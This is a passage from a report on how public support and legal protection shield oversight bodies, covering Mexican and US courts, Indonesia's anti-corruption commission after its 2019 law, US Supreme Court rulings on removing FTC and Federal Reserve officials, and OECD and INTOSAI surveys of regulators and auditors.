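But in 2008 it emerged that employees of the bureau had stolen money it had seized, and parliament dismissed Loskutovs. His supporters had resisted an attack that looked political, but the theft gave politicians a reason that looked legitimate and was much harder to oppose. Public support seems to protect an agency head only when people can recognise the dismissal as interference.

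### How courts seek publicity

Courts cannot gain supporters by answering complaints from the public, and Vanberg's model implies that a government can safely ignore a ruling that goes unnoticed. In *Judicial Power and Strategic Communication in Mexico* (2010) and earlier articles, the political scientist Jeffrey Staton studied how judges try to solve this problem.

A constitutional reform in 1994 gave Mexico's Supreme Court much wider powers to strike down laws. The court then began to promote its work through the media. Staton found that it was more likely to publicise a decision that struck down a policy than one that upheld it. This makes sense if the purpose is to deter the government from defying the court, since the government has nothing to defy when it wins.

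Staton also sees a tension between making the court's work visible and preserving its legitimacy. People respect courts partly because they believe that judges decide impartially according to the law. A court that campaigns for attention may look like another political player, and closer coverage may show the public how much the judges disagree.

His evidence is stronger on what judges try to do than on whether it works, because a court may publicise its most important rulings, which newspapers would have covered and governments would have obeyed anyway.

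Later events in Mexico show that publicity can do little against a popular government. In September 2024, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's coalition amended the constitution so that voters would elect all judges. The Supreme Court considered striking down parts of the reform but fell one vote short of the eight it needed. In June 2025, voters elected all nine members of the new court, only three of whom were sitting justices. López Obrador presented the reform as giving the people power over the courts, so many voters may have seen it as an improvement rather than an attack.

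A popular leader does not always win against a court, though. Franklin Roosevelt carried 46 of the 48 US states in 1936 and his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, but in 1937 the Senate rejected his plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. The court had begun to uphold his economic laws that spring, which removed much of the reason for the plan. Historians still disagree about whether political pressure caused that shift. If it did, the court kept its legal position by giving up some of its practical independence.

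### Do voters punish leaders who defy courts?

Experiments can test the threat of punishment directly. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

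Candidates who took such positions lost some votes, but few respondents were willing to abandon their own party's candidate over this. Voters with strong party loyalties or extreme policy views were the least willing. The lost votes therefore came mainly from moderate voters, who are fewer in a polarised country and would be unlikely to unseat politicians in safe seats.

Party loyalty also affects whether people see a proposal as an attack on the courts. In *Source Cues and Public Support for the Supreme Court* (2015), Tom Clark and Jonathan Kastellec asked Americans about plans to limit the court's independence, telling some respondents that Democrats in Congress supported the plan and others that Republicans did. Respondents viewed the plan more favourably when their own party supported it.

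Engst and Gschwend's European respondents, by contrast, consistently preferred reforms that kept courts independent. They were judging the reforms themselves, whereas Graham and Svolik's respondents had to weigh the courts against everything else they wanted from a politician, which is closer to what voters do in an election. Support for independent courts can therefore be both widespread and weak, and politicians have reason to care mainly about how many votes they would lose by weakening the courts.

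All these experiments use invented situations. A real case of defiance would bring weeks of news coverage and criticism from lawyers and opposition leaders, which might make voters care more. It would also give the leader time to persuade supporters that the judges were biased.

### News coverage as protection and pressure

Journalists criticise oversight bodies as well as exposing interference with them, though the constituency explanation usually treats the media as an ally. The last part of Maggetti's (2012) book on regulators' practical independence covers their relationship with the news media. In a related article, *The media accountability of independent regulatory agencies*, he compared newspaper coverage of the British and Swiss competition authorities to examine whether the press could hold regulators to account, given that voters cannot remove them. If it can, coverage limits a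 regulator's freedom as well as defending it.

Carpenter found evidence that media coverage can influence an agency's decisions. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), he examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review several hundred drugs between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease they treated received more coverage and had richer patient organisations. The FDA may have been right to hurry if coverage reflected how urgently patients needed a drug, but people with obscure diseases need treatment just as much and get little coverage.

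This study provides more evidence about attention than about independence from politicians, because coverage could have affected the FDA directly, through its concern for its reputation, or indirectly, through members of Congress who read the same stories.

### When public support protects an oversight body and when it distorts its work

Public support protects a body best against attacks that people can recognise, such as the attempt to dismiss Loskutovs while he was investigating politicians. It helps less against a quiet reassignment, a vacancy or a decision not to prosecute. Supporters must also be able to punish those responsible, which people in Hong Kong can hardly do now, and be willing to act against their own party, as few of Graham and Svolik's respondents were. A body whose supporters come from several parties is safer, because no single leader can win them all over.

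The need for public support can make a body cautious. In *The Limits of Judicial Independence* (2010), Clark found that the US Supreme Court struck down fewer federal laws after members of Congress introduced more bills to restrict it. Few of these bills had any chance of passing, but Clark argues that the justices saw them as a sign that the court was losing public support and avoided further conflict. A court that holds back whenever it becomes unpopular is least able to protect people the majority dislikes.

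An oversight body can be right to respond to the public. The law requires the ICAC to consider complaints, and residents had good reason to want more investigators on building contracts after the Wang Fuk Court fire. The danger is that public opinion will decide how cases end as well as which ones to open, because a body that depends on its popularity will find it hard to clear a hated suspect or pursue a well-liked one.

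Legal rules can reduce this temptation. The ICAC cannot drop an investigation until its Operations Review Committee has examined the case, so officers have to explain to people outside the agency why it should be closed. In 2025 a subcommittee considered 1,570 completed minor investigations, and the full committee received reports on 14 major ones. The committee would be a stronger safeguard if the Chief Executive did not appoint its members.

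## What happened when legal protection was removed: Indonesia and the United States

Indonesia's anti-corruption commission and several US regulators lost legal protection while many people were still willing to defend them. These cases help to distinguish the effect of legal protection from the effect of having supporters.

### Why a change in the law is informative

Comparing an oversight body before and after a legal change avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. A country's wealth, political habits and courts rarely change much within a year or two, so they are unlikely to be the reason if a regulator becomes more compliant soon after losing its protection.

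Other things change along with the law, though. A government that removes a body's protection usually already wants to interfere with it, and might have done so without changing the law. It often installs new leaders at the same time. Supporters may also give up on a body that looks weaker, so a fall in public trust can be a result of the legal change as well as a separate cause of decline.

Comparing a body that lost its legal protection with a similar one that kept it can help isolate the effect of the law. Suppose a commission opened 100 cases a year before a reform and 60 after it, while the comparable commission fell from 100 to 80. The reform would then be a plausible cause of only 20 of the 40 lost cases. Indonesia has no such comparison, but the United States has a rough one. On the same day in 2026, its Supreme Court ended legal protection for one regulator and upheld it for the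 central bank.

### How Indonesians defended the KPK

A 2002 law established Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) and made it independent of the president and the police. The law also let it tap phones without a judge's permission and, unlike Hong Kong's commission, prosecute its own cases. In the KPK's early years, courts convicted almost everyone it charged, including former ministers and members of parliament.

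In 2009 a senior police detective, whose phone the KPK had tapped, compared the commission to a gecko challenging a crocodile. The police then arrested two of its deputy chairs, Bibit Samad Rianto and Chandra Hamzah. More than a million people joined a Facebook group supporting them. On live television, the Constitutional Court played wiretapped calls in which a businessman appeared to discuss with officials how to frame the two men. President Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono appointed a panel to examine the case, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

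In 2012 the KPK investigated a police general over the purchase of driving simulators. Police officers went to the KPK's headquarters one night to arrest an investigator on the case, Novel Baswedan, over a shooting in 2004. A crowd of activists gathered to protect the building, and the officers left without him. A few days later, Yudhoyono told the police to leave the general's case to the KPK, and a court sent the general to prison. Parliament was holding back money for a new KPK headquarters that year, so people donated coins towards it.

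The third conflict ended less well for the KPK. In January 2015 it named Budi Gunawan, the new president's choice for national police chief, as a corruption suspect. The police arrested one KPK leader and named another as a suspect. Protesters adopted the slogan "Save KPK", and President Joko Widodo withdrew Budi's nomination. But he also suspended both KPK leaders, and a court ruled that the KPK had no authority to treat Budi as a suspect. Budi became deputy police chief that April.

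These episodes are good evidence that public support can deter interference. Each began with an arrest that the public could easily recognise as retaliation, and a directly elected president could intervene. They do not prove that public support can replace a statute, because the KPK kept its legal powers throughout. The police could arrest its leaders but could not change who employed its investigators or who approved its wiretaps.

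### The 2019 law

Parliament changed those things in September 2019, passing a new KPK law 12 days after taking up the bill.

| | 2002 law | 2019 law |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Independent state body | Part of the executive, though the text still calls its work independent |
| Staff | The KPK's own employees | Civil servants |
| Phone taps | The KPK decides | A new supervisory board must approve them |
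| Dropping an investigation | Not allowed | Allowed if the case is unfinished after two years |

Students led some of the largest protests since the fall of the dictator Suharto in 1998, and five people died. The pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia found that about three-quarters of people who knew about the law wanted the president to cancel it by emergency regulation. Widodo postponed a new criminal code that the protesters also opposed, but let the KPK law stand.

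The KPK's supporters had not deserted it, but they lost because their opponents were in a stronger position than before. Widodo had won his second and final term that April and would not face voters again. Almost every party in parliament backed the law, so voters who opposed it had no obvious party to turn to. The biggest protests also came after the vote, when only a new legal act could undo the law, whereas in 2009 and 2012 the president only had to restrain the police.

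### The KPK after 2019

The new law required KPK staff to become civil servants. To do so, 1,351 employees had to take a civics test that included questions about their religious and personal views. Seventy-five failed, and the KPK dismissed 57 people in September 2021. They included Novel Baswedan, who had led the arrest of the fisheries minister the year before. Indonesia's ombudsman found maladministration in the test, and its human rights commission found violations of the employees' rights. Widodo had said publicly that failing the test should not by itself be grounds for dismissal, but he did not stop the dismissals.

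The law's clearest effect was to make staff easier to remove. The police arrested Novel in 2012, drawing a crowd, but failed to remove him. Nine years later, a personnel procedure removed him and dozens of his colleagues. This was possible only because the law had changed their employment status.

The number of cases also fell. The KPK is best known for sting operations, in which investigators catch officials taking bribes.

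| Year | Sting operations |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 17 |
| 2017 | 19 |
| 2018 | 30 |
| 2019 | 21 |
| 2020 | 7 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 10 |
| 2023 | 8 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 11 |

The number of KPK stings fell from an average of about 22 a year in 2016–2019 to about eight in 2020–2025. The pandemic made investigations harder at first, but the average for 2022–2025 was still only 8.5. However, the KPK carried out only five stings in each of 2014 and 2015, under the old law. Because 2016–2019 was unusually busy, comparing it with later years probably exaggerates the reform's effect.

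Parliament also chose a new KPK chair, the police general Firli Bahuri, in the same month that it passed the law. The police named him as a suspect in an extortion case in 2023, and he left office. A leader like this could have damaged the commission under the old statute too. In 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement for the supervisory board's approval, but the number of stings did not return to its earlier level, which suggests that this provision was not the main obstacle.

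The KPK's conviction rate changed less. Courts still convicted most of the people it charged, although acquittals, once almost unknown, became a little more common. However, an agency can keep its conviction rate high by avoiding powerful suspects.

Public trust fell only after the law passed. In polls by the newspaper *Kompas*, the share of people with a positive view of the KPK fell from nearly 90% in early 2015 to about 56% in mid-2024, then recovered to about 73% in early 2025. If the KPK's independence had depended on public support, one would expect support to have fallen first.

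The KPK still pursues senior government figures. It arrested a serving deputy minister in August 2025 and named a former religious affairs minister as a suspect in January 2026. But President Prabowo Subianto, who took office in 2024, granted an amnesty to Hasto Kristiyanto, a senior politician, a week after a court convicted him of bribery in a KPK case. The president could have granted the amnesty under the 2002 law too.

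Indonesia's case supports the idea that law and outside support are complements. Public support worked while the KPK had its legal protection, but could not make up for losing it.

### The dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the president acted before the law changed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Since 1914, the law has let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

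President Franklin Roosevelt tested that clause in 1933 by dismissing a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so its members did not have to answer to the president. Congress relied on this decision when it set up many later agencies.

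President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he told them their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) counts dozens of dismissals of officials with for-cause protection since the start of Trump's second term, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

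A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order because *Humphrey's Executor* had settled the question. The Supreme Court suspended the order in September 2025, so Slaughter lost her post nine months before the Court ruled that her legal protection was invalid.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. The court overruled anything that was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

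### The exception for bodies without executive power

The ruling does not cover a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". The Supreme Court did not define executive power fully, but it named three things the FTC does that count:

- making rules with the force of law
- deciding cases against companies in its own hearings
- suing on behalf of the United States.

Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. One example is the Government Accountability Office, which belongs to Congress and audits federal spending. Its head can be removed only by impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress, according to the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute.

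The exception therefore allows for-cause protection for bodies that investigate and report, but not for most bodies that can also punish. A future US regulator with the power to issue binding rules, whether for AI or anything else, would probably lack that protection.

The court left other questions open, including the position of specialist courts such as the Tax Court and whether presidents may directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

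It struck down only the limit on dismissal and left the FTC's powers in place. Congress had granted those powers, under some 80 statutes, to a commission it believed would be independent. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress could take them back, but a president would probably veto such a law, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### Is presidential control more democratic?

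The majority's main argument from principle is about accountability to voters, who elect the president but not the members of the FTC. If the president controls every official who carries out the law, voters who dislike the results "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". If a commissioner can defy the president, they can blame each other. Roberts took this point from Alexander Hamilton, who warned that shared executive power tends to hide mistakes.

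Roberts also denied that independent agencies are free of politics. He argued that removing the president's influence often just increases the influence of Congress, which controls an agency's budget and can summon its members. If he is right, some agencies that seem independent depend on Congress instead of the president.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that a government needs not only accountability but also stability and impartial decisions, which Congress and many presidents had agreed to balance against presidential control. She quoted early American writers who feared that officials would become servile if they could lose their jobs at any moment.

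She added that the president already had other ways to influence the FTC, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget. The FTC's priorities had shifted under each recent president. This counters the claim that the commission was out of control, but it also weakens the case for its old protection, because the commission had less practical independence to lose.

The accountability argument is strongest for policy choices. Voters can reasonably expect an election to influence whether the government tolerates more mergers, for example. The argument is much weaker for bodies that check the government itself. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees who say they were dismissed unlawfully. If the president can dismiss its members for ruling against the administration, voters may never learn of the abuses for which they are supposed to hold the president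 accountable.

Elections are also a poor way to punish a president for interfering with one agency, because voters judge a whole record at once and a president in a second term cannot run again. Widodo could not run again either when he let the KPK law stand.

### Why Lisa Cook kept her post

Also on 29 June 2026, the court decided a case about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused one of them, Lisa Cook, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Trump posted on social media that she "must resign, now!!!" and announced her dismissal five days after the accusation became public. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before.

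In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority held that the law entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that a social media post was not enough. The hearing could be as simple as a written exchange.

The majority also rejected the government's view that almost any concern about a governor's conduct is sufficient cause. It said courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement. Without such limits, Roberts wrote, any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, and governors would bear this in mind when they voted.

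The decision protects Cook only for now. The court did not decide whether she had committed fraud. Presidents can still dismiss governors if they establish cause more carefully, as Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out.

### Law, history or markets?

The wording of the statutes cannot explain why the Federal Reserve kept its protection and the FTC lost it. The FTC's law lists specific grounds for dismissal, while the Federal Reserve's allows dismissal "for cause" without listing any. Based on wording alone, the FTC's members should have been at least as safe.

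The government's legal strategy explains part of the difference. The government argued that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional, but it accepted the Federal Reserve's protection and claimed only that it had met the requirement for cause. The court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection as constitutional, although it did not need to decide that question.

It justified this by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which were largely free of presidential control. Roberts wrote that the founders knew the dangers of even a suspicion that politicians were manipulating money, and that the Federal Reserve continues their tradition.

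Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, disputed the comparison between the Federal Reserve and the early banks. The early banks were corporations that provided banking services to the government but did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks. The Federal Reserve's designers modeled it on European central banks. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors, whereas the president nominates all seven Federal Reserve governors. The Federal Reserve can also fine banks, which looks much like the executive power that led to the FTC losing its protection.

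Justice Elena Kagan had argued against the distinction from the opposite side a year earlier, writing in a dissent that the Federal Reserve's independence had the same constitutional foundations as that of other agencies (quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed*, 2025). Sotomayor thought history supported the FTC too, because Congress had been creating commissions with similar protection since 1887.

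The court therefore had a legal reason, based on history, for making the exception, but it was not compelling. Fear of economic damage helps to explain why the justices wanted the exception. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the US and world economies. Roberts gave a similar reason for settling the question immediately, although the government had not raised that question.

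Roberts's and Kavanaugh's votes were particularly important because only they sided with the president in the FTC case and against him in Cook's. The other seven justices supported the same side in both. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented in Cook's case without rejecting the exception. She thought the court should not have reached the question yet, and saw "serious tension" with the FTC ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

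Market movements only partly support the economic explanation. On 21 April 2025, after Trump attacked the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 2.4%. The next day Trump said he had no intention of dismissing Powell, and the index rose 2.5%, though news about tariffs also affected trading. But on 26 August, the day after Trump announced Cook's dismissal, the index rose slightly.

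Investors may have stayed calm because they expected the courts to protect Cook, or because one governor has only one vote on interest rates. Either way, Cook's dismissal had not caused a crisis, and the court was responding to what might happen if the Federal Reserve lost its independence.

The best explanation is that concern about the economy gave the justices a reason to protect the Federal Reserve, and the history of the early banks gave them a way to do it without also protecting the FTC. Two similar guarantees had very different value depending on who would suffer if they failed, which fits the constituency explanation better than the statutory one. But the Federal Reserve's supporters still needed a clause for the court to enforce, and Cook would have had no case if the law had let presidents dismiss governors at will.

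### The inspectors general

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. They have weaker protection than Cook because a president may dismiss them for almost any reason. The law requires only 30 days' notice to Congress and a "substantive rationale".

An unwritten rule that new presidents keep the inspectors general they inherit used to add to this protection. Michael Gilbert, a law professor whom the Karsh Institute interviewed, traces the rule to the anger in both parties after President Reagan dismissed inspectors general on taking office in 1981. Later presidents generally followed it.

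In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, effective immediately, in short emails that cited changing priorities. He did not give Congress the notice or the detailed reasons required by law. Senators from both parties asked for an explanation, but Congress did not force him to reverse the dismissals.

Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, found that Trump had broken the law but refused to put them back in office. She reasoned that if she did, he could give the proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

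The president formally dismissed both Cook and the inspectors general without following the procedure the law required. Only Cook stayed in office, largely because of what the procedure was meant to protect. A hearing could help Cook show that the president lacked cause, whereas proper notice would only have delayed the inspectors general's removal. A procedural rule gives an official little security if the president can follow it and still make the same decision.

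Reinstatement during a lawsuit has been rare for other officials too.

| Official | Body | Limit on dismissal | In office while the case continued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Wilcox | National Labor Relations Board | Stated causes | Only briefly |
| Cathy Harris | MSPB | Stated causes | Only briefly |
| Rebecca Slaughter | FTC | Stated causes | Only briefly |
| Lisa Cook | Federal Reserve | "For cause" | Yes |
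| Eight inspectors general | Various departments | Notice and reasons | No |

The Congressional Research Service explains that, in the cases of Wilcox and Harris, the Supreme Court thought leaving dismissed officials in office would harm the government more than keeping them out would harm the officials. Such lawsuits can last more than a year, so an official who eventually wins may still miss much of the term.

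### What the US bodies did before and after

The most immediate effect was on the commissions' membership. The FTC went from five members of two parties to two Republicans. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that nothing now stops a president from dismissing members of the other party and leaving their seats empty. Sotomayor cited the FTC as proof that party-balance rules and long fixed terms lose their force once the president can dismiss members at will. Her point resembles Melton and Ginsburg's finding that rules on selecting and removing judges work only in combination.

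Dismissals also stopped some bodies from deciding cases. The labour board needs three members to do so, and Wilcox's dismissal in January 2025 left it with two. Apart from a few weeks when courts restored her to office, it could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members that December. The MSPB also could not issue final decisions for several months of 2025, while mass dismissals of civil servants were producing many new appeals.

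The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorums, the minimum number of members an agency needs to act, to limit presidential control, because the Senate could refuse to confirm new members until it was satisfied. But the labour board's experience shows that a quorum can also help a president who wants an agency to do nothing, because the president can now create vacancies by dismissing members.

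The FTC, by contrast, kept working. In September 2025, with no Democratic members, it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon over Prime subscriptions. The FTC had brought the case in 2023 under its previous leadership, so the judgment is not good evidence that the dismissals did no harm. Large cases take years, so enforcement totals for 2025 and 2026 partly reflect decisions by people who have since left.

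The FTC's choice of new targets may be more revealing. In May 2025 it demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised Elon Musk's social network X. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. This one investigation cannot show that the dismissals made the FTC more partisan, because Republicans had already accused it of pursuing X for political reasons under its previous, Democratic chair. But the commission no longer has members from the other party to vote against such decisions or publish a dissent, which makes partisan decisions harder for outsiders to recognise.

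## What regulators and auditors report in surveys

Unlike dismissals and court cases, a minister's phone call or a delayed payment usually leaves no public record. Researchers can uncover this kind of pressure by asking oversight bodies about it in surveys.

### The OECD's 2016 survey of regulators

The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) reports survey answers from 48 regulators in 26 countries, given between July and October 2015. All belonged to the OECD's network of economic regulators, which had about 80 members. A third of the respondents oversaw energy alone, and most of the others dealt with communications, transport or water. The questions covered instructions from the government, relations with industry, staff and budgets. Most concerned formal arrangements and usual practices, not how often anyone applied pressure.

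| Stage or subject | What the regulators reported |
|---|---|
| Nominating the head or board | The executive did this at 20 regulators, and selection committees or independent experts at eight |
| Security in office | 41 had fixed terms and clear rules on removal |
| General instructions | 12 received formal statements of the government's expectations, and eight of these called them binding or influential |
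| Individual decisions | Governments stated their preferences through public consultations (30 regulators), the media (five) or informal contact (four) |
| Staff | 27 followed government pay policy, and 14 had trouble finding skilled people |
| Later jobs | 24 restricted where former heads and board members could work |

Almost every regulator protected its leaders once they were in office, but governments often chose the candidates. A few regulators said this happened in private. The OECD considers nomination riskier than the formal appointment, which is usually more transparent and may involve a parliamentary hearing.

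Only four regulators mentioned informal contact as a way for the government to indicate which decision it wanted, although some dealt with ministry staff almost daily. The OECD suggests that informal contact could exert the strongest pressure because outsiders cannot monitor it. The figure may be low because ministers rarely use these conversations to influence decisions, because regulators regard such influence as normal, or because they prefer not to report it.

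In 2011 France's energy minister said that electricity users would get free smart meters, and the energy regulator's chairman replied publicly that the minister had no authority over the matter. Norway's communications regulator was the only respondent to say that the executive could overturn its individual decisions, and the ministry did so three times between 2013 and 2015.

Companies also lobby ministers and members of parliament to influence a regulator's decisions. This can make political interference hard to tell apart from industry influence, because a minister may be passing on a company's request.

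The OECD described the survey as confidential, which may have encouraged honest answers. But the published report names many of the regulators, and members of the network commented on drafts, so a regulator in a serious dispute with its minister had good reason not to mention the dispute.

### What has changed since 2016

The OECD has not published a repeat of this survey, but it uses a separate questionnaire to score regulators' governance every few years. *The governance of sector regulators*, an OECD chapter on the 2018 scores, covers 163 regulators in 47 countries. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025) covers 149 regulators in 42 countries.

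Independence scores hardly changed between the two editions. On a scale where 6 is best, the average for OECD countries rose from 4.11 to 4.14, according to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*. Scores for accountability, such as publishing draft decisions and performance data, rose a little more, from 4.29 to 4.44. Independent panels helped select the leaders of 47% of regulators in OECD countries in 2018 and 46% in 2023.

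Regulators' finances also seem to have changed little. Annual budgets were still the norm in 2018. The OECD's *Equipping agile and autonomous regulators* finds that about three in four regulators follow government pay scales, compared with 34 of 48 that did so at least partly in the 2016 survey.

These scores measure safeguards more than behaviour. Regulators and governments fill in the questionnaire together, so a regulator is unlikely to complain about its minister in it. Stable scores show that the rules have not improved much, but pressure on regulators could have grown or eased without changing the scores. The 2018 edition did cover some practices, and about 40% of air transport regulators said the government gave them guidance on individual cases or appeals, a much higher share than in other sectors.

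The OECD also reports early evidence that regulators' governance is correlated with some measures of market performance in energy and communications, but it does not claim that better governance caused the better performance.

### Surveys of national auditors

Supreme audit institutions check how governments spend public money. They are likely targets for interference because the ministries they criticise often control their funding. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports these institutions, surveys them every three years. IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023) reports the latest results, which cover 166 institutions.

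| Audit institutions reporting that | Share |
|---|---|
| The law sets conditions for appointing the head | 92% |
| The law protects the head's tenure, including against dismissal | 80% |
| The head experienced undue interference by the executive in 2021–2023 | 10% |
| They faced severe interference in choosing what to audit | 15% |
| The executive interfered in their budget process | 44% |
| They had full access to information | 46% |
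| They were fully free to publish reports | 66% |

Legal protection was most common for the head of the institution, and interference was least common there. *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence* similarly distinguishes obstructing audits from interfering indirectly through money, information and administration. This fits the prediction that a strong statute leads governments to interfere in less visible ways, but the survey answers do not show that any government switched from threatening auditors to cutting their budgets.

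Access to information has deteriorated sharply. The OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* notes that 70% of institutions reported full access in 2017. Even an auditor with a secure job and a broad legal mandate may be unable to do the work if ministries withhold documents.

### Legislatures, courts, media and civil society

*Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by the OECD and IDI, examines how informal factors, such as unwritten rules and relationships, affect auditors' independence. It draws on interviews, group discussions and a questionnaire that 50 audit institutions answered. Informal factors made up 58% of the answers about what strengthened independence and 43% of the answers about what undermined it. Legal factors made up the rest.

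Auditors may notice the law mainly when it gets in their way and notice allies when they need help. But these percentages measure how often respondents mentioned each factor, not how much it mattered. Because the project set out to study informal factors, it may also have prompted respondents to mention them.

According to the study's second chapter, the OECD's *How other actors shape the independence of supreme audit institutions*, legislatures can support these institutions by using audit findings in budget debates, courts by enforcing accountability, and civil society groups by publicising the findings. Heads of audit institutions told the researchers that advocacy by others was decisive when their independence was under threat.

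Each of these supporters has limits. A government with a parliamentary majority may in effect choose the chief auditor even if the law gives that choice to the legislature. Parliament also often sees the auditor's budget too late to influence it much. Only 20% of institutions in IDI's survey submitted their budget directly to the legislature, while 74% sent it first to the finance ministry. Forty-three percent of institutions had a legal right to appeal against interference to a supreme court or similar body, up from 39% in 2020.

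The evidence on media and civil society is mostly correlational. Auditors had more freedom to plan their work in countries where citizens and journalists were better able to hold the government to account. Almost 75% of audit institutions fully controlled their own administration in countries where state institutions checked one another well, compared with about half where such checks were weak.

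These correlations cannot settle the dispute between the statutory and constituency explanations, because good laws and strong supporters tend to occur together. In liberal democracies, 62% of institutions considered their legal framework fully adequate, compared with 32% elsewhere. IDI also tried regression analysis on its previous survey but had difficulty identifying strong causal relationships.

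### How far to trust these answers

Self-reports can reveal pressure that does not show up in statutes or turnover figures. In IDI's 2023 survey, 73 institutions reported interference in their budgets, but IDI opened only 18 cases between 2018 and 2025 under its scheme for responding to threats to auditors' independence. The figures are not directly comparable because the scheme deals with acute threats, but they suggest that most pressure never becomes a formal dispute.

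The people under the most pressure may be the least willing to report it. The invented figures below show how this could make a repressive country look better than an open one.

| Invented country | Auditors under pressure | Share of these who admit it | Auditors who report pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Repressive | 80% | 30% | 24% |

IDI's results do not show this reversal. Auditors in liberal democracies were almost twice as likely as those in closed autocracies to report freedom in choosing their audits. If auditors in autocracies are more afraid to complain, the true gap is probably wider.

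The 10% figure for interference against heads is probably too low for another reason. A chief auditor forced out by the government does not answer the survey, and the successor may be an ally who sees nothing wrong. IDI acknowledges that changes within an institution may lead it not to report interference. An auditor who has learned to avoid the defence ministry may also sincerely report complete freedom to choose audits.

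Many audit institutions in developing countries receive outside support, so some may exaggerate their lack of money in surveys. Regulators have reason to understate ministers' influence on their decisions, because admitting it could damage their credibility with investors.

### Budget control

There is strong evidence that executives control many oversight bodies' budgets. Only 41% of audit institutions could fully manage their own budget after it was approved, and even in high-income countries only 53% could. For eight regulators in the OECD's 2016 survey, the government set industry fees without a formal proposal from the regulator. Only two regulators negotiated their public funding for several years at a time. Annual funding was much more common, though the number of regulators with it is 11 in the OECD's text and 16 in its chart.

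The evidence that governments use this control to punish critics is much weaker. IDI's 44% includes cuts to proposed budgets, withheld payments and late release of funds. A finance ministry that trims every department's request in a recession could therefore count as interfering. Withholding money that parliament has already approved is more suspicious, but IDI does not report it separately.

Latvia shows how hard it can be to distinguish cost-cutting from pressure on a regulator. Its cabinet set the fee that funded the utilities regulator, while ministries held controlling stakes in companies that the regulator oversaw. During the global financial crisis, the cabinet cut the fee from 0.2% to 0.17%. The government may only have wanted to save companies money, but the cut also reduced the income of a body that regulated the government's own companies.

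IDI's chapter on institutional capacities says that budget interference was as common in 2023 as in 2020, but the summary of the IDI (2023) report says that interference in budget execution had increased. Audit institutions with enough money scored 0.82 on IDI's independence index, compared with 0.64 for those without. But the index includes financial autonomy, which explains part of this correlation.

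Better evidence would compare an auditor's funding before and after a damaging report with that of similar bodies over the same period.

### Freedom to publish

Answers about publication are easier to verify because outsiders can sometimes compare the number of audits an institution completed with the number it published. In the 2023 survey, 14% of institutions said they had no freedom to publish, and the same share published no audit reports. On average, institutions published 69% of their reports, down from 77% in 2020. If that average includes the 14% that published nothing, the others published an average of about 80%.

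Institutions were also less free to publish their reports than to submit them to the authorities. While 75% were fully free to submit them, only 66% were fully free to publish them. When a report reaches ministers or a parliamentary committee but not the public, journalists and voters have little to act on.

The decline since 2020 is less certain than the current level of restriction. IDI changed its questions about reporting between the two surveys, and not all the same institutions responded. Its score for freedom to publish fell by two points, much less than the publication rate did. Staff shortages or self-censorship might explain some of the difference.

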